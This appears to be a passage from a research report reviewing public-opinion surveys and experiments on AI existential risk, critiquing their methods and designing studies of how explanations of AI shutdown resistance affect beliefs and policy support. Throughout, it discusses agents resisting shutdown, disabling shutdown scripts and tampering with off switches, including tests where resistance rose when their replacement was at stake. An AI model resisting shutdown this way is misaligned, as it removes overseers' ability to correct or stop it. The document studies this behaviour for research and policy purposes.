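In March 2026, an audience at Harvard heard a much longer warning, a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people there for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

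About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the average rose from about 51% to 57%. Most (61%) didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

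| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved most, perhaps because they were hearing most of the arguments for the first time. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so people surprised by the talk might well have decided that they hadn't known much before. The experts' slight fall comes from two people.

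The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about the book, and 93% agreed before Soares spoke that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The survey therefore provides little evidence about how sceptics would react. It had no control group, so some of the change could have come from social pressure or from thinking about the question for an hour. One of the study's two authors had written the book and given the talk, which is a good reason for other researchers to repeat the study.

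For a mental-models study, the largest omission is that nobody asked attendees *why* AI would cause a catastrophe. An attendee might have raised their estimate after following the argument about goals and shutdown, or after picturing an angry robot. Attendees, especially newcomers, also became more confident in their estimates. Similarly, watching any of Chen and colleagues' videos made people more confident in their ratings of AI's mental capacities, however the video described AI. Confidence can evidently rise without accuracy rising to match, so a test of an explanation needs questions with right answers.

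Another objection to warnings like these is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK during 2024 (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, all on either AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

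The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe throughout. The paper's title is slightly firmer than its results, because in one experiment people who saw the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of tests, and a larger experiment a few weeks later didn't repeat it.

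Gilardi concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". That seems right for individual concern, since a person can rate two dangers eight out of ten. But legislatures have limited time, and research funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. An explanation of shutdown resistance is therefore unlikely to make its readers stop caring about biased hiring software, even if the wider debate competes for officials' time.

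### Misunderstandings each draft risks

None of these experiments used either draft, so the evidence is indirect at best.

| Draft | What a reader might wrongly conclude | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | The agent has feelings, and shutdown hurts it | Pauketat and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found similar inferences from other descriptions |
| Survival | Agents resist whatever their task or instructions | Untested |
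| Survival | AI in general is out of control | Human-sounding wording had little effect in Hou and colleagues, but they didn't test a wish to live |
| Causes | Without feelings, an agent can't be dangerous | Untested, though the machine video made people feel more positive about language models |
| Causes | A clear instruction always stops the behaviour | Untested |
| Causes | If researchers disagree about the cause, the tests prove nothing | Untested |

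The survival draft is most likely to mislead readers about feelings. People's inferences became much weaker when they read about both of Corion's traits, so adding the sentence "An agent can do all this without feeling anything" should help. But that sentence would seem to conflict with "want to survive", and some readers would probably believe the more vivid of the two.

The other likely error could do more practical harm. A reader who thinks agents resist shutdown because they want to live will probably see little point in writing clearer instructions, although these often work in tests. A manager who made this mistake might give up on the easiest precaution available.

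The causes draft, by contrast, could sound too reassuring. People who watched the machine video rated their feelings about language models at 4.98 out of 7, compared with 4.48 for people who watched nothing. Feeling warmly towards a technology isn't the same as thinking it safe, but a writer should check whether "imitating stories" leads readers to dismiss the behaviour as make-believe.

Either draft might lead readers to blame the AI and overlook the people who built it or gave it access. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user gave an AI a harmless goal, and the AI chose a harmful way to reach it that lost money. Participants blamed the AI more than the user. In Hou and colleagues' scenarios, which mostly involved a person misusing AI or relying on its mistakes, people on average held the AI less responsible than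 either the user or the developer. Blame seems to depend more on what happened in the story than on the verbs, and both drafts tell the same story. A sentence about who trained the agent and who set its permissions might help, but this too is untested.

### A trial of the two drafts

The cheapest test is to ask a dozen people to read a draft and retell it in their own words. If several say that the agent was scared of dying, the writer can find the sentence that gave them that idea before paying for a large experiment.

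The experiment should randomly assign people to read one of four texts: the survival draft, the survival draft with the sentence about feelings added, the causes draft, or a passage of similar length on an unrelated topic, such as machine translation. The two survival versions differ by one sentence, so comparing them would show what that sentence changes. The survival and causes drafts differ in many ways, so comparing them would show only which works better as a whole.

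After people receive an explanation or warning, the researcher should ask some questions that have right answers, such as whether a chatbot without tools could delete its own shutdown script, whether a program with no feelings could stop somebody switching it off, and whether the evidence comes from tests or everyday use. For other questions, such as whether an agent would still resist after finishing its job, the researcher should record the answer without scoring it as right or wrong. The researcher should also ask separately how worried people are about agents resisting shutdown and about AI in general, to see whether worry about the first has spread to the second.

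Effects on worry are likely to be small, so the experiment has to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size $d$ between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n\approx\frac{16}{d^2}$$

people. An effect of 0.2 takes about 400 people per text. One as small as autonomy's effect on perceived harm in the last Corion experiment, about 0.11, takes about 1,300, or more than 5,000 across the four texts.

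Pauketat, Chen, Hou, and Hoes and Gilardi all recruited through Prolific. Random assignment keeps the comparison between texts fair even in an unusual sample, but the texts may affect other people more or less strongly. Prolific users have more experience of AI than most people, and many will have heard that models sometimes resist shutdown. The trial should therefore also recruit people who have never used a chatbot, because "some AI systems want to survive" may be the first thing they learn about the subject.

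## Relating beliefs about AI goals to support for policy

Suppose a survey shows that people who expect AI agents to resist shutdown are also more likely to support strict AI rules. They may want the rules because of that belief. But people who already distrust AI companies might want strict rules anyway, and might also expect shutdown resistance because they pay more attention to news about misbehaving agents. If so, explaining shutdown resistance to everyone else would do little to increase support for the rules.

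Support can also mean approving of a rule when a pollster describes it, choosing it over an alternative, or writing to a politician about it. A belief about AI goals might affect any of these without affecting the others.

### Knowledge scores and opposition to advanced AI

The survey published by the Future of Life Institute comes closest to linking the expert belief to a policy view. Bryson Gillette, which ran the survey, compared respondents by knowledge score. It classed respondents as opponents of developing a kind of AI under current conditions if they wanted nobody ever to develop it, or wanted developers to confirm first that they could control it and make it safe. It classed them as supporters if they wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as fast as possible.

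| | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level AI: opposed | 71% | 58% | 45% |
| Expert-level AI: ambiguous | 20% | 23% | 25% |
| Expert-level AI: in favour | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| Superhuman AI: opposed | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Superhuman AI: ambiguous | 13% | 16% | 20% |
| Superhuman AI: in favour | 13% | 15% | 23% |

The 71% is probably a misprint. High scorers' answers on expert-level AI add up to 109%, and the three groups' figures imply that about 59% of all respondents were opposed, although the firm reports 57%. A figure of 62% would fix both problems and shrink the gap between high and low scorers from 26 points to 17. The figures for superhuman AI have neither problem and show a gap of 23 points, so high scorers do seem to be more cautious.

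Self-rated knowledge had the opposite relationship with support. Among people who called their knowledge advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of low scorers. The figure was 52% among people who work in AI or machine learning. However, these workers' most popular approach was "heavily regulated development", so at least a few of them must have supported both. Low scorers were similarly inconsistent, since their second most popular approach was an immediate pause. Respondents rated each approach separately, and some apparently agreed with any that sounded reasonable.

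The gap between high and low scorers doesn't show that knowledge makes people cautious, because high scorers were older and older people were more often opposed. People aged 55 and over made up 44% of those opposed to expert-level AI but only about 38% of US adults, which implies that about 64% of that age group were opposed, compared with 51% of younger adults. Since 47% of high scorers were 55 or over, a rough calculation suggests that age would explain only about 6 points of the gap even if no low scorers were that old.

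Education is an even less likely explanation. High scorers were more likely to have been to college, but so were people in favour of expert-level AI. Adjusting for education might therefore make the gap slightly wider.

The way the knowledge score is calculated may explain more of its link with caution. The score counts "already can" as the correct answer to two questions, whether AI can deceive humans and whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Someone who gets 10 of the other 14 items right scores 12 and counts as a high scorer if they answer "already can" to both, but scores 10 and counts as moderate if they answer "never" to both. A person who distrusts AI might answer "already can" without having heard of any tests, and would still get credit for knowledge.

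High scorers also gave more definite answers on subjects unrelated to AI goals. The table shows how many people thought each benefit was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and how many thought each risk was a good reason not to.

| Reason | High score | Low score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit: curing diseases | 91% | 68% | 23 points |
| Risk: AI systems coordinating without humans | 72% | 50% | 22 points |
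| Risk: concentration of wealth and power | 72% | 55% | 17 points |
| Risk: AI systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways | 72% | 56% | 16 points |
| Risk: mass unemployment | 67% | 53% | 14 points |

The gap between high and low scorers is about the same for harmful goals as for wealth and power. If beliefs about AI goals were the main reason for high scorers' caution, the gap should be especially wide for harmful goals. The similar gaps suggest that high scorers are more engaged with the whole subject. People who often choose "not sure" would get a low score and also seem less worried.

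A fairer test would compare people who answered differently about shutdown but scored the same on the other items. That comparison isn't possible with the published totals.

### Perceived risk and trust

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS supplement. They wanted to know what predicts support for slowing AI development and for banning advanced AI. They used regression, which estimates how much each factor adds to the prediction when the others stay the same:

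$$\text{support}=\beta_1(\text{perceived risk})+\beta_2(\text{trust in government})+\dots+e.$$

Each $\beta$ is in standard deviations, so a $\beta$ of 0.5 means that people one standard deviation higher on a factor are half a standard deviation higher on support. The model also included age, gender, income, education, ethnicity, politics and exposure to AI.

| Factor | Slowing development | Banning advanced AI |
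|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Education | 0.03 (could be chance) | 0.01 (could be chance) |

Perceived risk was by far the best predictor of support. Each extra point on its seven-point scale was associated with about half a point more support for slowing development. Demographic factors and exposure to AI explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in support. Adding trust raised this to between 20% and 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

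Bullock and colleagues write that people who trust the government more favour regulation, but this holds only when comparing people with similar trust in AI companies and AI technology. Without that adjustment, people who said they trusted governments more were less likely to support slowing AI down (a correlation of −0.28), probably because they also tended to trust the companies and the technology.

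Some of the link between perceived risk and policy support may come from people who agree with most statements. According to the Sentience Institute, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% agreed with a statement opposing it. These add up to 108%, so some people must have agreed with both. Bullock and colleagues partly corrected for this by reversing the opposing statement when they calculated support for slowing development. Their measures of perceived risk and support for bans had no reversed statements, which may be one reason the link between those two was stronger.

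Perceived risk was also an average, of agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the US and future generations. Someone could agree with all four because they worry about criminals, careless companies or rogue agents. Bullock and colleagues therefore showed that people who worry more about AI tend to support regulation more, but they didn't show that beliefs about AI goals are related to that support. They also say they couldn't test cause and effect with these data.

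Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to agree that it needs regulation, and so were people who knew more about it, even after adjustment for age, education and income. The link with knowledge fits the pattern in the Bryson Gillette scores, but it doesn't show which pieces of knowledge matter.

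In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) used a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. Their model included the statement "I fear AI will become uncontrollable", but they conclude that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the EU's rules were adequate. The second result is unsurprising, since thinking the rules are inadequate is close to wanting more of them. Still, two people with the same fear of losing control could disagree about a new law because one thinks the existing rules are enough.

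In the Corion experiments by Pauketat and colleagues, describing an AI as autonomous had no detectable effect on support for bans.

### How much room there is for a difference

Beliefs about AI goals can't make much difference to support for a policy that nearly everyone favors. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of US adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In the same poll, 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents harming humanity than about people using AI to do so.

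These figures limit how much of the support could come from worry about agents. Even if every person in the 33% supported the standards, support among everyone else would still have to be 79% to reach 86% overall. In general, if a share $p$ of people hold a belief and a share $s$ support a policy, believers can be more supportive than everyone else by at most

$$\frac{1-s}{1-p}$$

when $s$ is at least $p$. Here that is 0.14/0.67, or 21 percentage points, and the real difference is probably much smaller. Similarly, 25% of adults were not so concerned, or not concerned at all, that future AI could threaten human survival. Only 14% did not support the standards, so at least 11 of those 25 points must be people who supported them anyway.

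*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports similar agreement in a late September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 8 in 10 adults gave high priority to keeping AI under human control, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans. The parties differed much more on whether AI is developing too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). People can therefore agree on human control even if they disagree about how urgent the problem is.

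The most direct question about shutdown comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute, a US advocacy group, designed and ran the poll of 1,007 likely voters itself in June 2026. In the poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6% disagreed. The question did not mention any drawbacks or specify how the switch would work, so it could have meant cutting power to a data centre or withdrawing customers' access to a model.

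People can want an off switch without expecting a machine to resist it. Escalators, for example, have emergency stop buttons because clothing gets caught in them. The 86% could include both people who expect AI to make mistakes and people who expect it to resist being shut down. A belief about AI goals would be more likely to affect where people want the switch than whether they want one, since only those who expect an agent to interfere have a special reason to put the switch beyond its reach.

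Nobody has measured a difference in approval of safety rules in general between people with different beliefs about AI goals, and the polls indicate that any difference could only be modest. The difference could be larger for bans and pauses, where opinion is more divided.

### Choosing between policies

Asking people to choose between policies reveals more than asking whether they approve of each one, because they can approve of them all. The AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between three policies, two at a time: mandatory safety standards, a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, and no regulation.

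| Choice | Preferred policy | Other policy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | No regulation, 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | Standards, 66% | Ban, 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% | 20% |

Support for the ban was 63% or 21% depending on the alternative offered, so people could cite this poll to claim either that most voters want to ban more powerful AI or that few do. The wording may also have raised support for the standards, because they were described as stopping AI from being used to make bioweapons or from evading human control. Respondents who had never thought about an AI evading control read in the question that standards would prevent it.

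A question can also include a drawback of a policy. Quinnipiac used slower development, but that is a benefit to the 64% of adults who told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast. Falling behind another country is a better drawback to use. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% of Americans thought it extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in developing AI, while 22% thought it not too important or not important at all. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that slightly under half of respondents in the AP-NORC poll gave high priority to competing with China.

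Many people still choose safety when it means giving up something they value. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead in AI. Republicans were less keen, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. A majority in an earlier survey by the firm had also supported keeping America's lead, so indifference to China does not explain voters' preference for safety.

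*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports an even larger majority in a Fox News poll, with 8 in 10 voters favouring careful development and 2 in 10 favouring rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But "careful" is an attractive word, and the careful option left out the risk that the US might lose its lead. The Change Research question is better because it included the policy's downside in the option itself.

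Lundgren and Tallberg measured how individual features of a policy affect support for it, using a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal prioritised safety or innovation, put governments or companies in charge, and applied nationally or internationally. People chose proposals that prioritised safety 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritised innovation. The other two features had effects only about a quarter as large.

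The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as riskier and among those who found its effects on society less predictable. Unpredictability is the closest that any of these studies of policy choice came to measuring a belief about how AI behaves. But people can find AI's effects unpredictable for other reasons, such as not knowing which jobs will disappear. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied the proposals, so their results show that prioritising safety made people choose a proposal more often. Because they did not also vary how people saw AI, they can't show that seeing it as unpredictable made people value safety more.

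Some people who think AI might destroy humanity don't support pausing its development. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 48% of respondents in Politico's September 2026 poll agreed that AI was advanced enough for development to pause, while 63% saw at least a moderate risk that it would destroy humanity. At a minimum, then, nearly a quarter of the people who saw that risk did not support a pause. They may have thought that a pause wouldn't work, that other countries would ignore it, or that "moderate" meant a very small chance.

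These studies therefore link the choice of policy to perceived risk, but none compares people who expect an AI to resist shutdown with people who don't. They also leave out the policy choices this belief would most likely affect. For example, a voter who thinks agents resist only when instructions conflict might prefer mandatory testing to a ban, while one who thinks every capable system will try to survive might prefer the ban because testing would only confirm what they already expect.

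### What would make people act

Most people who support a policy never take action to promote it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 people, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

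Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. A message got a high score if people often picked it as most compelling and rarely as least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Each theme had only three messages, so a single message could change a theme's average a lot. For example, an unpopular message about an AI therapist greatly lowered the average for mental health.

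The scores are relative, because respondents had to choose a most and a least compelling message even if they would have acted on all 18 or none. The test shows which themes people preferred, but it didn't measure how many people any message would mobilise or whether anyone went on to act.

Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared a lot about jobs, but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone may therefore find the winning theme, jobs, compelling but respond by signing up for a course rather than taking political action.

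Ron Theusch, a truck driver the Associated Press interviewed about the AP-NORC poll, was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, but said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." More worry about jobs or robots might not lead someone like him to contact a politician unless he first believed that doing so could work.

Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to press for regulation and argue that campaigns about jobs and children can create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. That may be true of general safety rules, but it seems less likely for rules about shutdown. A campaign about jobs could succeed by winning money for retraining, which would not stop an AI agent from tampering with its off switch.

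The test also can't show whether beliefs about AI goals affect willingness to act, because Trippenbach and colleagues didn't measure or vary those beliefs. A message about extinction may fail because people find extinction remote or frightening, or because they can't see how an AI would cause it. Explaining shutdown resistance could help only with the last problem.

### A study that could settle the question

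Bullock and colleagues left the AIMS ratings of power-seeking, motivations and goals out of their regression. The data are public, so researchers could start by adding these ratings and checking whether they improve the prediction of support for bans among people with the same trust and perceived risk. The result would still be a correlation, and the ratings don't cover resistance by an AI trying to complete an assigned task. But if the ratings didn't improve the prediction, a large effect of these beliefs on support for bans would look less likely.

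To establish whether a belief about AI goals affects support for policy, researchers need to change that belief in some people and not in others. Every text in the experiment should describe the same behaviour, such as an agent disabling the script that will switch it off, so that no text is much more alarming than another. The explanations should differ. One text could report tests in which agents resisted more when other people depended on their work, and another could report tests in which they misbehaved more when their own replacement was at stake. The SurvAIval study found both, so neither text would have to mislead anyone. A control text could describe the behaviour without explaining it.

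About a month before they read anything, participants would answer questions about AI goals, trust, party and worry. The delay would make it harder for them to guess what the study is about. After reading, they would answer these questions:

1. Would an agent resist shutdown if it had already finished its job? This checks whether the text changed what they expect an agent to do.
2. How worried are they about AI? If one text raises worry more than the others, any effect on policy could come from the worry.
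3. Do they support safety rules in general?
4. Which would they choose from pairs of specific rules? These could include an off switch beyond the agent's reach, limits on agents' permissions, mandatory testing and a temporary ban, each with a cost such as a year's delay or a lost lead over another country.
5. Would they like to send a letter to their representative, for or against new rules? The researchers would count the letters that people actually sent.

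If the texts differ only in their effect on the belief, the researchers can estimate how much the belief matters:

$$\text{effect of the belief}=\frac{\text{difference in support between the texts}}{\text{difference in belief between the texts}}.$$

Suppose one text raises the share of people who expect an agent to resist shutdown after finishing its job by 20 percentage points, and the share who choose an off switch the agent can't reach by 2 points. Among people whose belief depended on the text, the belief would then have raised support for that switch by 10 points. This estimate would be wrong if the text also affected support in some other way, for example by making people distrust AI companies, so the researchers have to measure worry and trust again afterwards.

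The study would have to be large. When the outcome is a choice between policies, the earlier formula for the number of readers per text becomes

$$n\approx\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

where $p$ is the share of people who choose a policy and $\delta$ is the difference between two texts. If about half choose a rule, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 1,600 people per text. Detecting a difference of 2 points takes 10,000, so an effect as small as the one in the example would be easy to miss. Letters are harder still because so few people send them. Detecting a rise from 3% to 5% takes about 1,500 people per text, and a smaller rise would take many more.

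Researchers should repeat the questions a month later, because a choice made straight after reading a text may not last. If beliefs have changed but choices between rules have not, then beliefs about AI goals probably have little effect on policy views. If the texts didn't change beliefs, the researchers won't have learned whether such a change affects policy views, and they will need better texts.
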